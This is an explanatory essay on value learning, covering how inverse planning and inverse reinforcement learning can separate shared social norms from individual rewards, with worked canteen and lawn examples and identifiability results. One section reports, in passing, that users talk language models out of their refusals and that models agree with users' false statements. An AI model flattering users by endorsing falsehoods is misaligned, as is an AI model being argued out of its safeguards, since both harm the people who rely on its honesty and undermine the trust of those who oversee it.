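# Separating Social Norms from Individual Rewards in Value Learning

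## Wants, rules and what a choice reveals

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do, usually so that a computer system can act on the answer. One difficulty is that people often do things they don't want to do in order to follow their group's rules. Some value-learning models therefore represent shared rules and individual wants as separate causes of behavior.

A visitor from abroad is eating lunch in a canteen and sees a stranger carry a tray across the room to the return point, though there is no sign about returning trays. The stranger may like to leave a table clear, or may be following a local norm and would rather have walked straight out. Tan and Ong based an experiment on this scene in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019). The difference matters to the visitor, who also has a tray, because a norm would apply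 to the visitor too, whereas the stranger's fondness for tidy tables would not.

### The terms

A private reward is what an individual wants from an outcome, apart from any rule about it. It need not be selfish. A diner who clears the table out of sympathy for the kitchen staff acts on a private reward, because the diner would feel that sympathy even if the canteen had no rule about clearing tables. "Desire" means the same thing below.

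A social norm is a standard, shared in a group, that classifies behavior as acceptable or unacceptable. Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most members of the group do, from the injunctive norm, which is what they think people should do. The two can differ. In some canteens, nearly everybody leaves their tray behind, even though nearly everybody disapproves of doing so. Tan and Ong set descriptive norms aside because an observer can learn them by watching and counting. Injunctive norms are harder to learn because they consist of what people think.

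Inverse planning is the inference of the goals and beliefs behind an agent's actions, on the assumption that the agent plans more or less well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, worked it out as a calculation. The observer starts with a model of how likely each action would be under each possible goal, and then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

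P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal afterwards. In an example from Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. The extra walking makes sense if she knows the Mexican truck is there and likes its food best, so an observer infers both.

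Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning version of this idea. It uses behavior over time to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for agents who always act optimally. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust say the largest real application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

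Real people do not always take the best option, so most models allow for some noise. Boltzmann choice is the usual way to do it. Better options are more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

Here U(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. The formula is still the standard assumption in training language models on human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Rawat and Rust trace how economists derive the same formula differently. Economists assume that the person always chooses the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so the "noise"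 is the observer's ignorance of those reasons.

If β = 1 and someone who can either return a tray or leave it returns it 80% of the time, they must value returning it about 1.4 units more than leaving it. The formula gives only this difference. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) makes the general point that such choices depend only on differences in value between actions, so several reward functions can fit the same behavior. The formula also doesn't identify the source of the 1.4 units, which could be a taste for clear tables or the motivation to follow a rule, minus the trouble of the walk in either case.

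### When a rule is a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition of social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A behavioral rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to conform to it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to conform (a normative expectation). Some people comply only if they also believe that others may punish a breach, with anything from gossip to ostracism.

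On this account, following a norm is a kind of preference, but unlike a private reward it has conditions attached, which suggests a test. If a diner would no longer want to return her tray once she believed that nobody else returned theirs, or that nobody minded either way, she had been following a norm; otherwise, she has reasons of her own. Bicchieri's example of a practice that fails the test is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, similarly distinguish norms from "social preferences" such as a general dislike of inequality. Social preferences are stable dispositions that a person takes from one setting to the next, whereas a norm belongs to a particular group and kind of situation.

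Bicchieri restricts social norms to situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The canteen is a minor case, because each diner would like to find a clear table but also to skip the walk.

A norm in this sense can exist even when nobody visibly follows it. Bicchieri cites a 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who reportedly mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and be owed a favor. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity among them, yet the norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night. Prohibitions are hard to detect for a similar reason. If a rule against staring at passers-by works, a newcomer sees nobody stare, but would see the same if nobody wanted to. Bicchieri concludes that one cannot identify a norm from behavior alone, without some assessment of what people believe and expect.

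The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood. On this account, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. The two accounts seem to differ on a canteen where every diner privately thinks the tray rule silly but believes that the others take it seriously. Bicchieri would count the rule as a norm because the diners have the relevant expectations, even though those expectations are mistaken. On the rival account there seems to be no norm, since hardly anyone holds the supporting attitude. The difference may not matter much for the visitor, because the diners return their trays in either case.

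### One tray, worked through

We can illustrate the inference with invented numbers. Before seeing anything, the visitor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the canteen has a tray norm. Each diner has a 0.2 chance of wanting to return trays, independently of the norm and of the other diners. If there is no norm and a diner doesn't want to return trays, they still return theirs with probability 0.1, perhaps because the return point is on the way out. The table lists the four possibilities for the stranger.

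| Norm in force | Stranger wants to return trays | Prior | Chance of returning | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The last column adds up to 0.545, the overall probability that the stranger returns the tray. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's contribution by that total. The rows with a norm contribute 0.415, so the probability of the norm rises from 0.5 to 0.415 / 0.545, or 0.76. The rows with a desire contribute 0.185, so the probability that the stranger wants to return trays rises from 0.2 to 0.34. The most likely combination, at 0.59, is that there is a norm and the stranger does not want to return trays.

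If a waiter then tells the visitor that the canteen has no such norm, only the top two rows remain possible, and the probability of the desire rises to 0.090 / 0.130, or 0.69. If the waiter instead confirms the norm, only the bottom two rows remain possible, and the probability falls to 0.095 / 0.415, or 0.23, almost its starting value.

### Explaining away

That fall from 0.34 to 0.23 is an instance of explaining away, in which confirming one cause of an event gives an observer less reason to suppose another. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example with the same structure. A patient has a fever that several kinds of mosquito carry. Proof that one kind bit the patient makes a bite from another kind less likely, while proof that the first kind did not bite makes it more likely. Cruz and colleagues call this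 second effect augmentation, and it corresponds to the jump to 0.69.

Before the stranger got up, the visitor would have learned nothing about the stranger's tastes from the waiter's news, because norm and desire were assumed to be independent. They become linked once the visitor has seen an act that either could have produced.

The effect depends on how the causes combine. In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) analyze when it occurs. For the tray, explaining away occurs if the chance of returning it with both causes times the chance with neither is less than the chance with desire only times the chance with norm only. The first product is 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, and the second is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The first is much smaller because either cause is nearly sufficient alone. If the return point were so far away that only a diner with both motives would bother, the inequality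 would reverse, and learning of the norm would raise the probability of the desire.

The effect can also be undone when the causes tend to occur together, as Cruz and colleagues point out. Norms and desires may well occur together, since people can come to like what their group expects of them. Suppose the chances of returning a tray are the same as before, but half of all diners like the chore where there is a norm and only one in twenty where there is none. After one returned tray, the probability that the diner likes the chore is 0.51, and confirming the norm now raises it slightly, to 0.54. So the visitor needs some view about where tastes come from to interpret the waiter's news.

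The same logic applies to social pressures that are less like rules. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for discomfort to the usual penalty for physical effort, and make the discomfort penalty larger for people who are not close. If Alice and Bob eat from one burrito, an observer infers that they are intimate, because sharing would otherwise be uncomfortable. The inference is weaker if the truck had only one burrito left, since hunger and short supply explain the sharing. Cruz and colleagues report that people do make this kind of adjustment, known as explaining away, but less than the probabilities warrant.

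### More diners

The visitor is still fairly unsure after seeing one diner return a tray, but can watch other diners too. If there is a norm, a diner whose tastes are unknown returns the tray with probability 0.83 (that is, 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8). If there is none, the probability is 0.26. Each new diner who returns a tray therefore multiplies the odds on the norm by about 3.2. After five different diners return their trays, the odds are roughly 330 to 1, and the norm has a probability of about 0.997. If a sixth leaves the tray, this falls only to 0.987, which seems right, since norms usually survive some deviance.

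The other diners also change what the visitor should think of the first stranger. After all five trays, the probability that this stranger wants to return trays has dropped from 0.34 to 0.23, although the stranger has done nothing more. It drops because the other four diners' actions are evidence for the norm, and the norm explains the stranger's act.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that desires are independent across diners. Without a norm, five returned trays would require several separate coincidences of taste or convenience, which is why the norm is so probable. If the visitor had watched one diner with fixed tastes on five days, a single coincidence would be enough, and the probability of the norm would reach only 0.78. A taste shared by all five diners would have the same effect.

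The example also treated the norm as a yes-or-no matter and assumed the probabilities of returning a tray. A usable model has to derive those probabilities from an account of how a norm and a desire combine in one decision. How should it represent the two causes? Given a representation, can behavioral data separate them, or will different mixtures of norm and desire always fit equally well? Even if the visitor correctly infers that the stranger returns trays because of the norm and dislikes doing it, a friend or AI assistant who wanted to help the stranger would still have to decide whether to act on the norm or the dislike.

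## Ways to write a norm into a model of choice

There are several ways to combine a norm and a private reward in one formula, and a simple choice is enough to compare them.

A walker can follow a path around a lawn or cut across the grass, but there is a norm against crossing. Crossing saves s minutes. The walker privately cares only about time, so we can measure everything in minutes and set the value of going around to zero. The table gives five ways to represent the norm.

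| How the norm enters | Value of crossing | What the walker does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | s − c, where c is this walker's violation cost | Crosses once s exceeds c |
| Hard constraint | No value, because crossing is not an option | Never crosses |
| Shared reward component | s − g, where g is the same for everybody | Crosses once s exceeds g, like everybody else with the same private reward |
| Changed desire | s − d, where d is a dislike of treading on grass that the walker acquired from the norm | Crosses once s exceeds d, even on lawns with no norm |
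| Conditional norm | s − c if the walker expects enough others to comply, otherwise s | Crosses for any saving once others seem to cross |

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use the penalty for simulated agents who learn the rules of their group. They represent a norm as a function v that equals 1 if an agent's behavior violates the norm and 0 if it complies. In simplified form, the agent's utility is

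U(a) = R(a) − C × v(a)

where R is private reward and C is the violation cost, the amount by which breaking the norm lowers the agent's utility apart from any punishment. C can differ between agents. If an agent is unsure whether the norm exists, the formula multiplies C by the norm's probability. A walker with a violation cost of six minutes who gives the norm a 50% chance of existing will therefore cross to save more than three.

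Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of crossing rises gradually with the time saved instead of jumping at the threshold. With β = 1 per minute, a walker who is sure of the norm and treats breaking it as equal to losing six minutes crosses 12% of the time when crossing saves four minutes, 50% when it saves six, and 88% when it saves eight.

Because v is all or nothing, the first step onto the grass brings the same penalty as the whole crossing, so this walker should either stay off or take the full shortcut. *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change* (Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee, 2024) instead uses a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between what a person does and what the standard requires. Small departures bring very little penalty, so people in this model compromise, for example by cutting a corner.

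Under the hard constraint, the walker maximizes R(a) over only the actions with v(a) = 0. This is too strict for a model of people, because an observer who saw one person cross would have to conclude that there was no norm. One remedy is to give each person a compliance propensity, the probability that they follow an applicable norm. A walker with a propensity of 0.9 crosses 10% of the time whether crossing saves two minutes or twenty, whereas a walker modeled with a penalty crosses more often as the time saved grows.

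Hard constraints can also conflict and leave no permitted action, for example if one norm forbids crossing the lawn and another requires immediate help for somebody who collapses on the far side. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* proposes that an agent in such a conflict minimize total violation costs. This fits its observation that norms range from things people frown upon to things they forbid.

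For a single walker, a shared reward component g works just like a penalty, but the two differ across people. If g is the same for everybody, someone who crosses when others don't must have a stronger private reason, such as being late. On the penalty model, that person may instead care less about the norm. A shared component also includes any other preferences people have in common, such as a dislike of wet shoes, even if they have nothing to do with a rule.

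An internalized norm changes the desire itself, so a person follows it without outside pressure. An observer can detect this by watching the person in a place that doesn't have the norm. For example, a walker who has internalized the rule against stepping on the grass will keep off it even in a foreign park where everyone else is picnicking on it.

The conditional norm expresses Bicchieri's account as a formula, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* adopts a similar definition. In this model, a worn track across the lawn can change what the walker does, even though the time saved and the walker's tastes stay the same. Alger and colleagues also include beliefs about what others do and expect, but these beliefs shift behavior gradually rather than switching the norm on and off. Each person who behaves differently changes what others observe, so a small change can spread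 until the group has a new norm.

### Obligations need a memory

The lawn rule is a prohibition, and an observer can detect a violation from a single step. The tray norm is an obligation, which begins when the diner finishes eating and ends when the tray is on the rack. Someone who sees a diner walk out empty-handed cannot tell whether the diner broke the norm, because the diner may have returned the tray a minute ago or may never have had one.

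Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a prohibition as a set of actions and a forbidden result. In their simulated orchard, one norm forbids agents from moving onto a square that has apples and lies in somebody else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. If two cleaners stand beside equally dirty rivers, one may have broken the norm because the time ran out, while the other is still within the limit because the trigger has only just occurred. The function v therefore has to take an agent's whole history as input, not just the current situation.

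Deadlines can also run from different points. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), which extends a language for writing policies, describes a doctor who must sign a report within 12 hours of the end of a patient's hospital stay. The patient must sign a discharge form before the scheduled end of the stay, with no particular starting time.

In the usual reinforcement learning models, the reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier events. For a fixed deadline, a modeler can add a countdown to the description of the situation, but this kind of fix doesn't always work. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites proofs that memoryless rewards cannot capture some requirements about events over time, and notes that tracking the history might take unbounded memory.

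Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the planning problem by having their agents ignore an obligation until something triggers it, and only then plan how to fulfill it. The agents therefore never plan ahead to avoid the trigger, whereas a diner who dislikes carrying trays back may buy a sandwich to take away.

### When a constraint and a penalty agree

Suppose the walker's penalty for crossing a lawn equals six minutes of walking. Under the penalty model without noise, the walker crosses whenever that saves more than six minutes. Under the constraint model, the walker never crosses, even to save an hour. If no lawn in town saves more than five minutes, the two models predict the same behavior.

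The Lagrange multiplier links a limit on violations to a penalty for each violation. Suppose crossing would save a walker 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 minutes on ten different mornings, and the norm allows four crossings. The walker saves the most time by crossing on the mornings that save 7, 8, 9 and 10 minutes. A walker who has no limit but faces a six-minute penalty per crossing, and crosses only when the time saved exceeds the penalty, would choose the same mornings.

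The multiplier is the price per violation that makes the limit and the penalty agree in this way. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives the general form:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: J_R − λ (J_C − α)

Here J_R is the expected reward (the minutes saved), J_C is the expected amount of violation (the number of crossings), α is the limit, and λ is the multiplier. In the example, any λ between six and seven makes four crossings optimal. The lower end of that range is also the value of permitting a fifth crossing, which would save six minutes.

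Suppose building work lengthens the path and doubles every saving. The walker with the fixed penalty of six now crosses seven times instead of four. The walker with the limit still crosses four times, because the multiplier rises to between twelve and fourteen. So a constraint behaves like a penalty that grows with the benefit of crossing. A ban is a limit of zero, so its multiplier must be at least as large as the biggest saving.

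Sometimes no fixed penalty can reproduce the effect of a limit. If every morning saves eight minutes, a walker with a penalty below eight crosses all ten times and a walker with a penalty above eight never crosses. At exactly eight, the walker is indifferent, so four crossings are no better than none or ten. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a continuous example in *Position*. They minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x, whose graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is less than 1, the solution is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if c is more than 1, it is 0, which gives up far more than the limit requires. For convex problems, however, they prove that the constrained solution is also optimal under a penalty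 equal to the multiplier.

The same problem arises for decisions over time. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize. For example, a walker might cross each morning with probability 0.4 to average four crossings in ten. A problem with a single reward function always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, so maximizing a merged reward may not reproduce the constrained behavior. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the assumption that it will "the scalarization fallacy", but allows an exception for extreme limits where one consideration dominates all the others. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that stationary reward functions, which stay the same over time, cannot express a broader class of goals that includes constrained problems.

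A fixed penalty can therefore imitate an outright ban if it exceeds every temptation that will ever arise, but a norm that tolerates occasional violations is harder to imitate. Limits and penalties also differ in accountability, which Ramirez and colleagues stress for machine learning. Anyone can check a limit of four crossings by counting, whereas with a penalty of six minutes per violation, an inspector has no number to check the count against. A designer can also relax the norm by lowering the penalty, without having to disclose that the norm has changed.

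### One framework for theories of compliance

In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) propose expressing the main psychological explanations of compliance in terms of reinforcement learning. Each theory then becomes a claim about which variable in a person's decision a norm changes. For instance, a walker who would feel guilty about leaving the path assigns a lower reward to doing so, while one who fears gossip predicts worse consequences. A third may stay on the path out of habit, because doing so was rewarded in the past.

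Separating norm compliance from private reward makes some disagreements easier to test. Experimenters have found that people who must decide quickly are often more cooperative, which might mean that compliance is habitual. Morris and Cushman caution that hurried people may instead become more prosocial, which would be a change in private reward, not compliance. The ideal experiment would vary both time pressure and the presence of a norm. If compliance is habitual, time pressure should matter only where there is a norm. Morris and Cushman note that researchers have often not run this experiment.

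A single framework may not cover all norm compliance. Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* offers an alternative that does not trace all compliance to one mechanism. A value-based model can also fit almost any behavior if the modeler is free to add suitable terms to the reward, so being able to restate a theory as a value-based model is only weak evidence that people decide that way.

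### Can an optimizer follow a norm at all?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that value-based models leave out what makes something a norm. On this view, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as ones it may not cross for any gain, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. The signal to stop cannot come from the system's ordinary reasoning, because that reasoning may be faulty, and any further calculation to check it would also need checking.

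Sarma holds that a system whose every step maximizes an objective can do neither of these things. Such a system puts all considerations on one scale and picks the highest total. If accuracy is worth 100 points, it will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma mainly criticizes language models trained on human ratings, because this training compresses every value into a single score. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly argues that training with a reward can instill a norm only as a penalty to weigh against other rewards, and cannot remove a type of action from the options a system considers.

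One response is to rank the goals, so that the system first minimizes violations and only then saves time. Sarma objects that a ranking hides a trade-off, because the system must stop pursuing the first goal at some point and turn to the second. This objection seems to fail for a yes/no norm when outcomes are certain. A walker who stays on the path has zero violations, and will not cross the grass however much time it would save. The objection is stronger when there is risk. If every route carries a tiny chance of stepping on the grass, the walker must either take absurd detours to reduce that chance or accept some risk to save time.

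The strongest reply starts from Sarma's own account of people. Evolution optimizes too, but Sarma explains that humans can follow norms because natural selection produced mental mechanisms that run by their own logic and do not calculate reproductive fitness. Something similar may be true of a language model. Training adjusts the network to score well, but the finished network does not have to calculate that score to produce text. It might have learned to treat breaking a norm as a penalty to weigh against other rewards, or it might have learned something closer to ruling out the violation before comparing options. Sarma answers that a disposition from such training is by definition a weighted part of the reward function, but this seems to confuse the training process with the trained system.

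The reply refutes the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that any existing model has closed options. Sarma cites users who talk models out of their refusals, and models that agree with a user's false statements. But people also give in under pressure, and Sarma still counts them as able to follow norms.

The narrower worry about training is harder to dismiss. Suppose a trainer fines a simulated walker each time it crosses a lawn, and crossing never saves more than ten minutes. The walker could have a perfect record either because the fine outweighs the time saved or because it doesn't treat crossing as an option. We therefore can't tell from the record whether it would cross to save an hour.

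The dispute affects how far people may rely on such systems. If Sarma is right, heavier penalties and larger models will not help, and a qualified person has to check every consequential output against the standards of the field. If the reply is right, developers could in principle earn some trust by testing a system under stronger temptations than it faced in training. Either way, developers have reason to state a non-negotiable rule separately from the reward, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* does. The disagreement matters most for norms that nobody can write down in full, because an external filter can enforce only rules that someone has specified.

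## When behavior can tell norms and private rewards apart

A model can have separate terms for a norm and a private reward even if no behavior could distinguish them. A model is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would uniquely determine its unknown quantities. A model with these two terms is not identifiable from data on one kind of choice in one setting.

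Suppose a person's utility is U(a) = R(a) − C × v(a), as in the penalty model, and the person follows Boltzmann choice. Dividing the probability of action a by that of action b cancels the sum in the formula, and taking logarithms leaves

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β (U(a) − U(b))

This is why Boltzmann choices reveal only differences in total utility. Now pick any number k and define a new private reward and a new violation cost:

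R*(a) = R(a) − k × v(a)

C* = C − k

The new utility is R*(a) − C* × v(a), which equals R(a) − C × v(a). Every action keeps its old utility, so it keeps its old probability. Setting k = C moves the whole norm into private reward, so the model then describes a person who simply dislikes the forbidden action.

The earlier diner's 1.4-unit preference for returning a tray could therefore even be the sum of +10 from a norm and −8.6 from a strong private dislike of carrying trays.

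### Why sharing helps only partly

Suppose we also assume that the norm affects everyone's preferences equally, while private rewards differ. Any difference between two people's preferences must then come from their private rewards. If returning beats leaving by 3 for Ann and by 1 for Ben, the gap of 2 is due entirely to their private rewards.

The overall level is still ambiguous, because we can subtract k × v(a) from everyone's private reward and k from the shared penalty without changing anyone's behavior. To fix the level, the observer has to assume something about private rewards, for example that they average to zero across people. Under that assumption, Ann and Ben's average of 2 would be the value of the norm, but the observer would also count any shared taste, such as the dislike of wet shoes, as part of the norm.

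Economists study a closely related problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when a researcher who sees how behavior is distributed in a population can infer that a group's average behavior influences its members. The researcher needs prior information about who belongs to which group, and even then the inference depends on how the variables that define the groups relate to those that directly affect behavior. In a later lecture, Manski (2006) contrasts two explanations of why members of a group behave alike. They may be responding to how common the behavior is in the group, or they may all face similar environments. Diners who return their trays because the rack stands by the exit would be an example of the second explanation.

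### Comparing two settings

A second setting can separate the norm from private reward if the norm is absent there. Suppose β = 1 and a diner returns the tray 88% of the time in a canteen with a tray norm, but only 27% of the time in a canteen without one. By the log formula, the reward for returning the tray minus the reward for leaving it is 2 in the first canteen and −1 in the second. Only private reward operates in the second canteen, so it contributes −1. If private reward is the same in both canteens, the norm contributes 2 − (−1) = 3.

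The proviso about private reward can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a longer walk to the rack in the second canteen, or because the norm itself has changed people's private rewards. Suppose regulars at the first canteen have internalized part of the norm and now get 1 unit of satisfaction from returning a tray anywhere. Their advantage of 2 for returning a tray at the first canteen then consists of −1 for the walk, 1 for this satisfaction and 2 for the part of the norm they have not internalized.

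An observer who compares these regulars with the second canteen's own regulars, who never acquired the taste, still gets 3 for the norm, although one unit of that is now something the first group wants. An observer who instead follows one regular from the first canteen to the second finds no preference between returning and leaving there, and gets 2 for the norm and 0 for private reward. The second result better describes what the regular now wants, but it doesn't show that the norm produced part of it. The right comparison therefore depends on whether we are asking about the norm's present pressure or its total influence, including its influence on tastes.

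### What remains possible in ordinary IRL

The discussion so far has treated each choice in isolation. When actions have later consequences, another ambiguity affects even the total of norm and private reward.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which rewards fit a given pattern of behavior. The agent in the paper makes Boltzmann choices over time, taking into account what each action leads to. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and V(s) the value of being in s, including everything that follows. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of anything one step later.

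With Boltzmann choice, (1/β) ln π(a|s) equals the long-run value of the action minus V(s). The long-run value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Putting these together and solving for the reward gives

reward(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer can estimate π and T by watching long enough, but behavior doesn't reveal V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, this formula gives exactly one reward function, and the observed behavior is optimal under it. They also show that with n situations and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but behavior supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each situation must add up to one. This leaves n unknowns free.

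In the canteen, suppose γ = 0.9 and the observer raises the assumed value of standing at the rack by 1. The formula then adds 1 to the reward for every way of leaving the rack and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for walking to it. The two changes cancel because a reward of 1 that comes one step later is worth 0.9 now. The observer therefore can't tell a diner who likes carrying the tray from one who likes having put it down, and more data of the same kind won't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about data for both IRL and economists' models of choice over time.

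However, the cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the same diner were in a hurry and discounted the next step by 0.5, the later reward would be worth only 0.5, while the reward for walking would still be 0.9 lower. The false reward function would then undervalue walking to the rack by 0.4 and predict too few returned trays, an error that watching the diner in a hurry would reveal.

The general result works in the same way. The observer writes the formula once for each of two environments, or for two discount factors, and subtracts one from the other. The reward is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behavior. Two environments that barely differ may technically satisfy this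 condition but still be useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward.

The choice of environments therefore matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment to watch the expert in next. Their algorithm first goes through all the environments in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward.

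None of this separates a norm's penalty from private reward. If the norm holds in both environments, the method returns the sum of the two. If it holds in only one, the rewards differ and the theorem doesn't apply. An observer could get around this by watching the person in two environments where the norm holds and two where it doesn't. Each pair determines one reward function up to a constant, so the difference between the two functions is the norm's penalty, up to a constant. The observer can remove that constant by finding an action that certainly breaks no rule. Like the comparison of two canteens, this design still needs private reward to stay the same across all four environments.

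### What an active constraint hides

Norms are harder to tell apart from private rewards when they work as limits rather than penalties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with an example that has a single situation and two actions, worth 0 and 2. The agent is allowed to take the action worth 2 at most three quarters of the time.

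For example, the better action might be crossing a lawn. With β = 1 and no limit, a walker would cross 88% of the time. The limit lowers this to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the limit applies the log formula and concludes that crossing is worth ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, instead of its true value of 2.

An observer who knows about the limit avoids this error but still cannot recover the private reward of 2. A walker for whom crossing is worth 1.1 would cross 75% of the time even without the limit. A walker for whom it is worth 2, or 20, would like to cross more often, but the limit keeps both at 75%. The observer can therefore infer that the private reward is at least 1.1 but cannot put an upper bound on it. If the norm allowed crossing up to 90% of the time, the limit would not affect a walker with a reward of 2, who would cross 88% of the time, and the observer could infer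 the reward from that rate.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general version. When no constraint binds, the possible rewards under Boltzmann choice are those that Cao and colleagues describe. Each active constraint, meaning one the agent meets with no slack, adds a direction in which the reward can grow indefinitely without changing behavior. An effective norm is often an active constraint, so the norms that change behavior most may also leave the most uncertainty about what people want.

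They also prove that an observer must know the reward up to a constant to predict behavior under altered circumstances and under any constraint limits, including none. One remedy is to restrict the possible reward functions in advance. If no combination of the permitted rewards looks like either a constraint's cost or the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found, the data determine the reward exactly. One can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent columns it has.

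A simulation shows how much the restriction matters. An agent moved around a grid of 36 cells, two of which held rewards, and could spend only about 2% of its discounted time in each of two forbidden zones. The learner knew the agent's behavior perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then lifted the constraints and measured how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on the learned reward.

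| What the learner assumed | Loss with the constraints in force | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the constraints; rewards only on the 20 edge cells | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Knew the constraints; rewards anywhere | Practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored the constraints; rewards only on the 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored the constraints; rewards anywhere | 0.010 | 0.59 |

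The last learner is the most worrying. It explained the constrained behavior fairly well by treating rules as the agent's own dislikes, then did worst once the rules were gone. Its good fit in the original setting was not evidence that it had learned what the agent wanted.

Even the successful learner was given the constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the ambiguity can be substantially greater when both constraints and rewards are unknown. Algorithms that fit shared constraints and individual rewards together need further assumptions.

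### Separating altruism by changing the group

The closest thing to a positive theorem concerns altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents in a Markov game, a model of several agents who act over time in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Each agent i has an intrinsic reward r_i, which plays the part of private reward, and an altruism level λ_i. In a group g of n agents, its effective reward is

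R_(g,i)(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i / (n − 1) × Σ r_k(s, a_k)

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

An observer who watches only a single group faces the same ambiguity as in ordinary IRL, even if they know all the altruism levels. But from one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. For example, whether a cook who reaches for a pan gets it depends on whether the partner steps aside or blocks the way. Changing the partner therefore serves as the second environment in the theorem by Cao and colleagues.

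The rank condition ensures that the partners' behavior differs enough between the two groups. For each action, the observer calculates where it leads on average, given how the partners in each group behave. Placing the results for the two groups side by side gives a matrix with two columns for each situation. Its rank must be one less than the number of columns, which means that the agent's value function can shift only by a constant. The condition fails if the partners in the two groups behave alike.

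By the main theorem, the observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if every agent appears in two groups that satisfy the condition. If there is one more agent than the game needs, three groups can be enough.

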